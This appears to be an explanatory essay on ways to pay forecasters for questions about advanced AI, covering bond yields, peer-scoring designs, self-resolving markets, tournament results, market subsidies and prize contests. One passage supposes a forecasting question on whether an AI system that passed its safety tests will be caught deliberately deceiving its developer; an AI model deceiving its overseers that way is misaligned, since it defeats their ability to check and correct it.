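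Chow and colleagues had considered inequality in their 2023 post and thought it would make little difference. They argued that rich investors have the most influence on prices, and that if those investors expect to become vastly richer, their wish to spend early will push interest rates up. They also doubted that growth of 30 percent a year could happen without benefiting everyone. They and Maresca disagree largely about who sets the price of safe bonds, and nobody can settle that from yields alone.

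Company spending suggests more optimism than the yields do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter argue that spending on this scale implies high but very uncertain expectations for growth. Uncertainty could also help explain low yields, because people who are unsure about their future income save more as a precaution.

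### From arrival to what comes after

Despite these problems, betting on bond prices has an advantage over most bets on advanced AI, because a trader can profit before it arrives. A trader who expects other investors to start taking AI seriously can bet against 30-year bonds now. If the 30-year real yield rises by one point, an inflation-protected bond that makes a single payment at the end loses about a quarter of its price, and the trader can take the profit immediately. But the profit depends on other people changing their minds, as it does in a chain of one-year markets.

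Yields can also contain some information about timing. If investors expected AI to make money worthless between five and ten years from now, 10-year yields should rise but 5-year yields should not. A sponsor could compare the two, but would first have to decide whether the Ramsey rule or something like Maresca's later model describes investors' behavior. A fall in yields means longer timelines under the Ramsey rule but could mean shorter ones under a model like Maresca's.

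Even the right model would not be enough to infer from interest rates what investors expect to happen after AI arrives. Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance that AI causes extinction within ten years. A foundation then develops a safety method that turns this into a 20 percent chance of abundance for everyone. Extra money is worth almost nothing in either case, so the 10-year yield does not change, even though the method has removed the extinction risk. Share prices might differ between the two cases, since investors could collect profits only under abundance. But Chow and colleagues note that rapid growth can also lower share prices, by making investors value future profits less. And even if share prices did rise, investors might be responding to a different safety method or to other news.

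## Scoring forecasters against each other instead of the outcome

Bond traders can make money before advanced AI arrives, but their prices reveal little about what they expect afterwards. Peer scoring lets a sponsor ask about the aftermath directly and still pay within days, because it compares each forecast with other people's forecasts instead of with the outcome. Even forecasters who expect AI to kill everyone can be paid in time to spend the money. Since the payment doesn't depend on the outcome, the outcome-dependent weights described earlier no longer matter.

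The drawback is that forecasters now earn money by predicting one another. A foundation might ask a researcher how likely its safety method is to work. If the researcher believes the chance is 30 percent but expects everyone else to say 50, the researcher earns the most by saying 50. Designers of peer scoring therefore look for rules that make honesty the best strategy, at least when everyone else is honest.

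### Matching another team's median

The simplest of these rules comes from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). The sponsor recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two teams that cannot see each other's work. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and the payment falls with the square of the error. On the $100 scale used earlier, if the other team's median is 35 percent, a forecaster who reports 30 percent receives $99.75 and one who reports 60 percent receives $93.75.

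The best report is therefore whatever the researcher expects the other median to be on average. Karger and colleagues give a simple model in which this equals the researcher's own belief. A forecaster who reports f gets a satisfaction of

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − C(e).

Here θ is the truth, m is the average of the other forecasts, and C(e) is the cost of effort e. The weight α measures how much the forecaster cares about being right, and π is the prize for agreeing with others. The best report is an average of the forecaster's estimates of θ and m, weighted by α and π. Each forecaster receives an independent, unbiased clue about the truth, which becomes more precise with effort. A forecaster who has only that clue expects the average of the other forecasts to match it, so the two estimates are equal. A bigger prize then leads to more effort.

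The result is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing their own answer while the others keep theirs. It depends on forecasters starting from the same beliefs and expecting the other team to be careful and unbiased.

Reciprocal scoring also suits causal questions, which even a long wait may not settle. In 2020, deaths might have been higher in places that required masks because governments required masks where deaths were rising. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters how many Americans would die of Covid-19 if the government immediately imposed a given policy and everything else stayed the same. The teams considered eleven single policies and two packages. A foundation could likewise ask how much the chance of a good outcome would rise if every AI company adopted its safety method tomorrow.

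### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted and loses points if it is less common. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio between its actual share and the geometric average of its predicted shares.

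Suppose 100 engineers each test a safety method once. They all know that a sound method passes 60 percent of such tests, that an unsound one passes 20 percent, and that before testing the method is equally likely to be either. An engineer whose test passes should think the method is 75 percent likely to be sound, and one whose test fails should think 33 percent. The sponsor asks each engineer whether the method is probably sound.

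The engineers whose tests passed expect 50 percent of the group to say yes (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20), and the others expect 33 percent. If the method is sound, about 60 percent say yes, but the average prediction is 43 percent, so "yes" scores ln(0.60/0.43), or about 0.34.

| Answer | Score if the method is sound | Score if it is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| No | −0.34 | +0.24 |

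An engineer who saw a pass expects 0.11 points from saying yes and −0.19 from saying no. One who saw a failure expects 0.05 from saying no and −0.28 from saying yes. Both do best by answering honestly, although the sponsor never finds out whether the method is sound. This works because people treat their own opinion as evidence of how common it is, and so expect it to be more popular than the rest of the group predicts. A second score rewards accurate predictions of the shares answering yes and no, so people have a reason to make those predictions carefully too.

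The method again guarantees only that honesty is an equilibrium, and only if the group is large, its members share a starting belief and each has one private clue. Lehmann adds that it accepts only answers from a fixed list, so a sponsor who wants probabilities has to offer ranges such as 0 to 10 percent. One research team used the method for experts' long-term forecasts of energy prices. Experts who expected the Australian oil price to rise by 11 to 25 percent or by more than 51 percent got high scores, but those in between got negative scores. No true price could make the middle forecast the worst of the three, so the assumptions must have failed.

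### A market that ends at random

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which forecasters answer one after another, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After every forecast there is a small fixed chance that the market ends, and the last forecast is then treated as the truth. The final few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else is paid according to how much they moved the market towards that last forecast.

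The payment uses a logarithmic score. If the previous forecast was q₀, the new one is q and the last one is r, the forecaster receives

r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Suppose one point is worth $100 and a forecaster moves the market from 30 to 50 percent. They gain $17 if the last forecast is 60 percent and lose $8 if it is 30 percent. Traders profit by predicting a later price, as in a chain of one-year markets, but here the process could finish within a week.

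As with a better-informed future judge, an honest forecaster should expect the last forecast to equal their own on average. But a dishonest one might mislead whoever comes next. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market forecast is 50 percent and the first forecaster's evidence implies 49 percent, though different evidence would have implied 99. The second forecaster knows almost nothing and believes whatever the first one reports. If the first claims 99 percent, both end up close to 99. When forecasts are scored on closeness alone, this earns a much higher score than honest agreement near 49, because the logarithmic rule gives higher scores to matching forecasts when they are confident.

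The remedy is to put enough well-informed people between each forecaster and the last one that a false report hardly affects the result. The number needed depends on how much each person knows. In the engineers' example, by the paper's formula, 50 later forecasters are enough to keep the expected effect of a lie below one percentage point. If a sound method passed 55 percent of tests and an unsound one 45 percent, the formula would give about 460. Fewer might be enough in practice, but clues about the world after AI are likely to be weak, which raises the number needed.

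If the last 50 participants receive a flat fee and the market has a 1 percent chance of ending after each forecast, it lasts for 100 forecasts on average, and each participant has about a 60 percent chance of being scored instead of receiving the fee. Because the ending is random, nobody can be sure of being among the last 50.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under five assumptions: (1) forecasters reason perfectly and care only about their average payment; (2) they share a starting belief; (3) different evidence leads to different forecasts, so others can work out what someone saw; (4) each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's, given the true outcome; and (5) nobody's evidence is worthless or close to conclusive. Everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium, but it pays nothing, except perhaps to the first forecaster, because no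 later forecaster improves on the previous forecast. This is an advantage over reciprocal scoring, which pays the full prize for uninformative agreement.

### Agreement on a shared mistake

Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger that forecasters will agree on an uninformed answer. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same figure. Serious modelling would lead to 500 million, a quick web search to 100 million, and no work to zero. Each of these figures is an equilibrium, because if two forecasters give it, the third can win only by giving it too.

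But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, only 500 million is left. They don't even need to know which forecaster is conscientious. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this with the idea of a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without talking because it stands out. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer stands out.

On a deferred question, a published forecast may stand out more than the truth. A team asked about extinction within five years of AGI can look up the 2 percent forecast on Metaculus and guess that the other team will do the same. If that figure is mistaken and the true risk is 20 percent, two teams that copy it will still both receive full payment, and no outcome will arrive in time to correct them.

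A forecaster who finds the mistake and reports 20 percent while the other team stays at 2 percent loses $3.24 on the $100 scale. Karger and colleagues reply that in a large team somebody else will probably find the same evidence. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5 percent. The forecaster can then report almost 20 percent, if whoever finds the evidence on the other team can persuade the rest.

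That reply works well for evidence such as an untranslated article, their example, but it is much weaker for an employee of an AI company who has seen unpublished test results. If each member of the other team has only a one in a thousand chance of learning of the results, there is about a 5 percent chance that anyone on the team does, and the employee's best report is 2.9 percent. The sponsor would probably value the employee's evidence more than anyone else's, but the payment rule gives the employee an incentive to withhold it.

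A self-resolving market treats such evidence better because later forecasters see the report and can learn from it. The employee who moves the forecast from 2 to 20 percent makes $30 if the market also ends at 20 percent, but loses $15 if later forecasters dismiss the report and move the forecast back to 2 percent. The employee can expect to profit from the move if they expect the last forecast to be above about 8 percent.

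Honest disagreement causes a similar problem. Say 60 of 100 forecasters believe the risk is 2 percent and the other 40 believe it is 20 percent, and each side has heard the other's arguments. If teams are drawn at random, both teams' medians will probably be 2 percent, so the 40 score best by reporting about 2 percent too. The sponsor then sees a consensus that 40 of the forecasters reject. None of the three designs handles this well, because all three rely on the assumption that people start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have seen.

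Friends on opposite teams can also cheat by agreeing on an answer in advance. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, using more than two teams, and monitoring how forecasters think about the questions. To discourage laziness, they suggest a competition within each team in which outside judges grade the written reasoning.

### When a self-resolving market is worth running

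Peter McCluskey, who in 2008 criticised an earlier proposal for markets that settle without reference to the truth, thinks the design by Srinivasan and colleagues is a modest improvement. In the earlier one, a manipulator could push the final price anywhere, and nobody had a reliable reason to correct it. In the new design, trading ends at random, so if 5 of 50 traders are manipulators, the chance that one of them makes the last forecast is about 10 percent. McCluskey still worries about manipulation, and doubts that traders will be honest if everyone is certain that the truth will never settle the market. Even a very small chance of a real resolution would help.

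McCluskey thinks these markets are useful when people expect later traders to know more but don't expect conclusive proof. They are pointless if nobody will ever learn more about the question, such as how many angels fit on the head of a pin, and unnecessary if proof is coming soon, because an ordinary market works. McCluskey's example of a suitable question is whether a social media site should have suppressed claims in the spring of 2020 that Covid-19 came from a laboratory. The evidence is better now, though still not decisive, so it would have been worth paying people in 2020 to predict today's opinion.

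McCluskey would like to see a market on whether AI will destroy humanity. It could work if weak evidence builds up gradually, such as how quickly AI systems improve and how far the leading one is ahead of its rivals. It would be biased against scenarios in which AI destroys everyone before traders learn anything new. A market that closes within a month largely avoids that bias, because few people expect AI to destroy humanity so soon, but traders will learn little before it closes. Keeping it open for ten years would allow more evidence to arrive, but would also bring back the long wait and the risk of dying before payment.

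### What happened when researchers tried it

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. After exclusions they had 1,284 participants, randomly divided into three groups of similar size. Everyone received $5. In one group, the five people closest to the real outcomes won $100 each. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes went to the five people closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who answered separately and competed on accuracy. In the third group, five people chosen at random won them.

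The table shows each group's median error, where zero is the average for the group with random prizes and lower numbers are better.

| Group | Error of central estimates | Error across the whole range of estimates | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
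| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On central estimates, the reciprocally scored group did as well as the group scored on outcomes, and both clearly beat the group given random prizes. On the wider measure, the group scored on outcomes did somewhat better (p = 0.03).

This is encouraging, but Lehmann points out that it did not test two equal teams predicting each other. Participants probably thought the panel they were predicting was much better informed, so an honest best guess at the truth was also a sensible guess at the panel's answer. The superforecasters had prizes tied to the real outcomes, which no panel could have on a deferred question. Skilled forecasters might also be better at colluding than members of the public.

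Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding answers that nobody can check, found the evidence that they work sparse and weak, and advises against using them in science, policy or business yet. One of the better results comes from a 2025 study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events, where ordinary scoring gives forecasters little reason to distinguish 2 percent from zero. Paying people for closeness to a combination of others' forecasts made them significantly more accurate than simply asking them, and about as accurate as using the Brier score. This is the most relevant finding for questions about extinction, though here too the researchers could check the forecasts.

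Another 2025 experiment measured effort directly. Participants guessed which of two boxes was the right one, and could do an unpaid task to see a marble from that box. Those betting on other people's answers did the task more often than those not rewarded for accuracy, but less often than those betting on the truth. Participants who did more of the task guessed better.

Peer scoring can also make answers worse. In a 2014 experiment, players received a simple signal and reported it over many rounds. Players whose reward depended on one another's reports soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while players on a fixed payment were more honest. But reporting the signal honestly took no effort. On a hard forecasting question, an unpaid participant may answer honestly without doing any research.

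Most of the many trials of the Bayesian Truth Serum hardly test it, because the scoring is so complicated that researchers usually tell participants only that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works. In one experiment, people donating real money gave 44 percent of their earnings, while people asked a hypothetical question said they would give 77 percent. A third group, also asked hypothetically but told that honest answers would earn the most, said 47 percent. But honesty is sure to earn the most only if everyone else is honest and the method's other assumptions are true, so sponsors who rely on this claim risk misleading people and losing their trust.

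No experiment in Lehmann's review tests the exact market designed by Srinivasan and colleagues, who call such tests the most important next step. In a 2020 trial of a simpler market that paid out at its closing price, traders estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as traders in an ordinary market, but many of them had failed a comprehension check and may not have noticed how the markets differed. A smaller trial in 2012 found slightly worse results than in an ordinary market, and on yes-or-no questions no group beat chance, including the ordinary market. In a study meant to test peer scoring for long-term forecasting, every group's average error was larger than random guessing would have produced.

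### Paying experts for long-range answers about AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 applied this idea to AI and other threats. In arguing for such tournaments, Karger and colleagues had proposed testing how well top forecasters predict each other's forecasts on topics that are hard to score in the ordinary way. From June to October, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made forecasts about near-term events and about risks up to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts, partly to learn whether those skills are early signs of reliability on long-range questions.

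According to the Longterm Wiki, the experts ended with a 20 percent estimate of a global catastrophe by 2100 and the superforecasters with 9 percent, and the gap was largest on AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing the best arguments, did not materially move either side. If participants had started from a common belief and updated on one another's evidence, as peer scoring assumes, their forecasts should have moved closer together. The tournament is therefore direct evidence that this assumption fails on the questions for which sponsors most want peer scoring.

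People who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk, and those most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. This doesn't show that the lower estimates are more reliable, because people often assume that others think as they do. If most participants give low estimates, someone with a low estimate will predict them well just by being typical, and pessimists would have the same advantage in a group where most people were worried.

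The later Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey, uses a different kind of peer judgment. On the scenario question mentioned earlier, experts predict what share of the panel will choose in December 2030 each of three options: slow, moderate or rapid progress. The organisers chose this form because it lets them reward forecasts on a question that no single official figure can settle. The panel will have seen what happened by then, so a mistake that everyone shares today may have been corrected. But forecasters can't learn their scores before 2030, so they don't get the immediate payment that makes peer scoring attractive.

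Scoring forecasters against each other also requires care with the payment rule. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and expects the whole panel to agree once the facts are known. A squared penalty, as in the Brier score, rewards a report of 20 percent, while an unsquared one rewards a report of zero. Someone who doesn't know the rule may give either number. A commenter on titotal's criticism of this question noted in its favour that asking what others will say can reduce the temptation to give a respectable answer, much as the Bayesian Truth Serum is supposed to.

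In 2026 the panel repeated a question from its first survey, about AI's effect on human society by 2040, and asked for new forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Repeating questions shows how opinions change as AI advances, but it doesn't test whether the forecasts are accurate.

### Do near-term results show whom to trust?

A sponsor could avoid peer scoring by paying people for accurate near-term forecasts and then trusting the most accurate forecasters on the long-range questions. The 2022 existential risk tournament is the best test of this approach so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* analyses the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by September 2025.

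Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both were far better than a sample of the educated public. Individually, though, they did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

Both groups underestimated AI. The figures below are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

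| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the ratios between the two columns gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view. That would be strong evidence if the four results were independent, but they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. On green technology, the experts' greater optimism made their forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Part of the experts' success on AI may therefore reflect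 a general expectation of fast technical change, which happened to be right in this case.

More importantly, the AI results concern speed, while the long-range disagreement is largely about danger. A superforecaster could accept that AI is improving much faster than expected and still think people will keep it under control. The Forecasting Research Institute found near-zero correlations, none statistically significant, between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of long-range risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not differ noticeably from the others on whether humanity will survive the century. With only 38 questions, luck could hide a modest relationship, but a sponsor currently has no grounds for picking one side by its record.

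Another 38 near-term questions would not help much if the two sides expect the same answers. They expected the same answers to many of the tournament's short-range questions, while disagreeing strongly about the risks those questions were supposed to foreshadow. The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, and neither answer would be much evidence about survival.

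The same problem affects a peer-scoring method called choice-matching, which pays people partly for the near-term accuracy of others who gave the same long-range answer. In Lehmann's example, people say how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and also forecast a fusion milestone for 2030. A fusion sceptic does best by answering honestly, because that groups them with other sceptics, whose milestone forecasts they trust. But if optimists and pessimists about AI make the same near-term forecasts, people earn the same whichever group they join, and the reward for honesty disappears.

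Peer scores may be more useful for spotting skill early. A 2023 study of two past tournaments scored resolved questions on their outcomes and open ones on closeness to other people's forecasts. The combined score identified the eventual best forecasters sooner than outcome scores alone, although the peer component predicted skill very well in one tournament and barely at all in the other. The forecasters all expected to be scored on outcomes eventually, so it is unclear whether the method would work on questions where they did not.

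Near-term questions would be better guides if their answers depended on what people disagree about. Suppose people who fear AI give a 60 percent chance that by 2028 a widely used system that passed its safety tests will be caught deliberately deceiving its developer, and people who don't fear it give 20 percent. A "yes" would favour the first group by 3 to 1, and a "no" would favour the second by 2 to 1. A sponsor could pay for both forecasts in ordinary money when the question resolves. Even a long series of such results would not settle whether the same people are right about systems far more capable than any they have seen.

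## What prizes and subsidies cost and what they buy

A sponsor can pay for forecasts by subsidising a market, offering a prize or hiring forecasters for a fee. Markets need a subsidy because people who trade only for profit have little reason to bet against each other. One trader can gain only what another loses, as Robin Hanson explains in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003). But if a sponsor is willing to lose money, well-informed traders can all expect a profit.

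Hanson's automated market maker works like the one described earlier, but with the logarithmic score. Once the answer is known, each trader receives

b × ln(new probability / old probability).

Both probabilities are for the correct answer, and b is a sum of money that sets the size of the stakes. Suppose b is $10,000 and the market starts at 50 percent. One trader raises the forecast to 70 percent, and another then raises it to 90 percent. If the answer is yes, the first makes $3,365 and the second $2,513. The sponsor pays $5,878, the same amount a single trader would have earned by moving the forecast from 50 to 90 percent. If the answer is no, the two traders together owe the sponsor $16,094.

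The sponsor loses the most when the final forecast gives the correct answer 100 percent. If the market started with equal probabilities for n answers, this maximum loss is b × ln(n), or $6,931 for two answers when b is $10,000. Chen and Pennock's *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* describes the loss as the cost of gathering information. If the final forecast is calibrated, the sponsor pays an average of $823 for a move from 50 to 70 percent and $3,681 for a move from 50 to 90 percent. If nobody moves the forecast, the sponsor pays nothing.

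For an unlikely disaster, the sponsor would start the market lower, perhaps at 2 percent. If that is a fair estimate, the sponsor loses at most $980 on average. But if the disaster happens and traders predicted it, the sponsor could owe $39,120. The logarithmic design rewards small corrections to low probabilities fairly well. A trader who rightly lowers 2 percent to 1 percent earns an average of $31. A market maker based on the Brier score, with the same $6,931 maximum loss from an even start, would pay less than $3 for the same correction. Chen and Pennock show that for a given maximum loss, no design can handle larger trades than another at every price. The Brier version handles larger trades near 50 percent.

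One market can also cover several questions. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 combinations of answers, and a market on all 16 has a maximum loss of $27,726, the same as four separate markets combined. Traders could then show how a safety method's chance of success depends on when advanced AI arrives.

*LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* treats the subsidy parameter, b, as a measure of the question's importance, and suggests lowering it once key information becomes public. It also points out that one sponsor pays for a forecast everybody can read. Several foundations that fund safety research could therefore reasonably share the cost.

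A larger subsidy does not solve the problem of money locked up for years. Traders in Hanson's market must deposit enough to cover their largest possible loss, so moving the forecast from 50 to 90 percent takes a deposit of $16,094, for a profit of at most $5,878. The same money would earn $10,121 over ten years at 5 percent interest. At that rate, even a trader who was certain of "yes" would stop buying at 61 cents. A larger subsidy raises b, which lets people buy more contracts at each price, but the return on each contract stays the same, so the same range of prices goes uncorrected. To narrow that range, the sponsor would also have to invest the deposits for the traders.

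### The price of delay

Suppose a reward is due in ten years, and the sponsor and the forecaster agree that there is a 20 percent chance it will be paid. To a forecaster who discounts at 10 percent a year, each promised dollar is worth 0.20/1.10^10, or about 8 cents today. The promise also costs the sponsor much less than a dollar, because the sponsor will probably never have to pay. If the sponsor can earn 5 percent a year on its money, the expected cost today is 0.20/1.05^10, or about 12 cents. The sponsor therefore spends about $1.59 for each dollar of value to the forecaster.

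The 20 percent cancels out of this calculation. As the critic of Gooen's proposal argued, an unlikely payment works like a tax on the forecaster's effort, but the sponsor keeps the proceeds. The extra 59 cents arises only because the forecaster is less patient than the sponsor.

Disagreement about the chance of payment is more expensive. If the forecaster puts the chance at 5 percent while the sponsor still puts it at 20 percent, each dollar of incentive costs the sponsor about $6.40.

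| Years until payment | Value today of a promised dollar, if the forecaster expects a 20% chance of payment | Sponsor's cost per dollar of incentive, if both expect 20% | Sponsor's cost if the forecaster expects 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 cents | $1.26 | $5.05 |
| 10 | 8 cents | $1.59 | $6.37 |
| 20 | 3 cents | $2.54 | $10.14 |
| 30 | 1 cent | $4.04 | $16.15 |

A sponsor can reduce this cost by making its promise more believable, for example by putting the money in a trust before anyone forecasts. But these averages leave out the capital the sponsor has to set aside. In the ten-year example, the sponsor must promise about $13,000 to give a forecaster $1,000 worth of incentive, and it must invest about $8,000 now to be sure of having the $13,000. The average cost is $1,592, but the other $6,400 is unavailable for grants until the question resolves or expires. If the forecaster expects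 a 5 percent chance of payment, the sponsor must invest about $32,000 to provide the same incentive.

The sponsor must also pay someone to manage the fund. If fees reduce its return from 5 to 4 percent, each dollar of incentive costs $1.75 instead of $1.59.

Forecasters may also dislike the risk. A 20 percent chance of $13,000 and a 5 percent chance of $52,000 are both worth about $2,600 on average, before discounting. But someone who has $50,000, and for whom each doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction, would trade the 20 percent chance for a certain $2,360 and the 5 percent chance for a certain $1,810. The sponsor would therefore have to promise even more.

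The possibility of extinction raises the cost further, because the calculation counts an unpaid reward as money the sponsor can still use. Suppose a quarter of the 80 percent chance of non-payment comes from extinction. The sponsor then has only a 60 percent chance of getting its $8,000 back in a world where it can still use the money. If it would otherwise have spent the money on safety research immediately, each dollar of incentive costs about $3.20.

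### Why contests reward exaggeration

Sponsors often prefer one big prize because it attracts attention and is simple to pay. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Jens Witkowski and colleagues doubt that the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for the best predictions of how users would rate films, would have attracted as much press if it had been split into many small payments. But with a single prize, reporting honestly is often a poor way to finish first, as in the earlier example of ten contestants.

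Suppose two people compete for a prize on one question. The first believes the event has an 80 percent chance, and the second believes it has a 90 percent chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which they think has a 20 percent chance. If the first reports 95 percent instead, they win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80 percent chance. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on college basketball, described doing something similar. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

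Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has only a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest report must sometimes do just as well. Their solution is a lottery. With n contestants, each one's chance of winning is

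1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. These chances always add up to 100 percent. Nobody can change the others' scores, so the best strategy is to maximise one's own expected score by reporting honestly. In the two-person example, the first contestant expects a 50.5 percent chance of winning from reporting 80 percent, and 49.4 percent from reporting 95.

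The incentive is weak because those figures differ so little. With 100 contestants, a $10,000 prize lottery gives each of them about the same incentive as paying everyone on a $100 scale. A day of research that moves a forecaster from 50 percent to a well-founded 70 adds 0.04 percentage points to their chance of winning, which is worth $4. If the prize has a 20 percent chance of being due in ten years, the research is worth about 30 cents today.

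With many questions, the sponsor can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But this result and the guarantee of honesty both require the questions to be independent, and questions about the world after advanced AI arrives are not. A simpler version, which holds one lottery on a randomly chosen question, keeps forecasters honest even when the questions are connected. However, with n forecasters, nobody can have more than a 2/n chance of winning, so this version can't reliably pick out the best forecaster.

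The lottery also needs a score with upper and lower limits, which rules out the logarithmic score and leaves little reward for distinguishing a 2 percent chance from zero. Exaggeration can sometimes help, however. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which the plain average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones, because honest forecasters all rely too heavily on the same public information. But they argue that better ways of combining forecasts are more accurate than a plain average and can use honest reports.

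Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question contest with 30 other players to measure how much a forecaster could gain by distorting forecasts. A forecaster who knew the true distribution for every question and reported it finished in the top three 13.5 percent of the time. Distorting the forecast on one question raised this to 16.2 percent, and distorting two raised it to 17.3 percent. Distorting a single forecast helped much less when the contest had more than about ten questions. But in another simulation with 30 questions and 100 players, some forecasters who distorted their answers still reached the top five about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for one who reported the true distributions.

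They also found faults in how existing platforms rank forecasters. If a site ranks people by their average Brier score and lets them choose their questions, a forecaster with an average of 0.16 should skip every question whose probability is between 20 and 80 percent, even if they know that probability exactly. For example, forecasting whether a safety method with a 30 percent chance of working will succeed would be expected to worsen their average. If a site adds up points instead, people can climb the rankings by copying the crowd's forecast on hundreds of questions.

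Contests also discourage people from sharing what they know. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize pool, the organisers eventually required at least three comments from each participant. One of the site's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that they commented less over time, especially when there was prize money, because it was better for them not to share. In a contest that ends when advanced AI arrives, someone with useful evidence about a safety method might withhold it for a decade, during which the sponsor could have used it.

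Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying people partly for improving the group's forecast, which gives them a reason to share information, but the sponsor then cannot fix the total prize money in advance. They also favour awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better forecasts. They warn, however, that people who want the reputation of coming first will still exaggerate, and that nobody will work hard if better forecasts earn only slightly more tickets.

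### A prize for changing the funder's mind

A sponsor can avoid waiting for outcomes to resolve by rewarding arguments instead of forecasts. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI. It put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20 percent and would pay $500,000 for published analysis that moved this estimate to 10 or 45 percent. It also estimated a 15 percent chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, losing control of it would cause human extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential, and it offered the same prize for moving that estimate to 7 or 35 percent.

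The fund expected that better answers would keep it from wasting hundreds of millions of dollars, so even large prizes could have been a bargain. Entrants could win within months, regardless of what AI eventually did, so they had no reason to understate the risk of extinction just because they couldn't collect a prize after it.

But the prize rewarded persuasion, so someone who believed that the 15 percent estimate should be 20 had little to gain by arguing for 20 and could win $500,000 by arguing successfully for 35. The fund acknowledged that it might be encouraging people to disagree with it, and offered $200,000 for a reference work by someone with views similar to its own. One reader worried that critics would attack arguments the fund did not rely on, and that the fund would then take the lack of winners as evidence that it was right.

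Entrants also had to trust the judges. The fund acknowledged that people might doubt whether anyone who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would concede that the spending was a mistake. It therefore arranged for the forecasting company Good Judgment to choose a panel of superforecasters, who would independently review some entries and identify anyone who deserved a prize but had not received one. The panelists had built their records on short-range questions, so the fund described them as a lay jury rather than experts on AI.

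FTX went bankrupt before the judging, while people were still working on their entries, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Nick Beckstead, whose probabilities the announcement had used, wrote that payment now seemed very unlikely and suggested entering a contest that another funder, Open Philanthropy, planned for 2023. The Future Fund had meant to accept entries for only three months, and FTX failed even within that time, so a prize due in ten years needs money that the sponsor's creditors cannot reach.

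### Rewards for surviving AGI

Others have proposed paying people after humanity has survived the arrival of AGI. A funder would look back, decide which work had helped, and reward it. People who needed money sooner could sell investors a share of their possible reward. The founders of Impact Markets, a platform later renamed GiveWiki, considered paying out whenever humanity had survived another year, or a year with AGI. They also considered a chain of funders with different time horizons, each buying claims from the one before.

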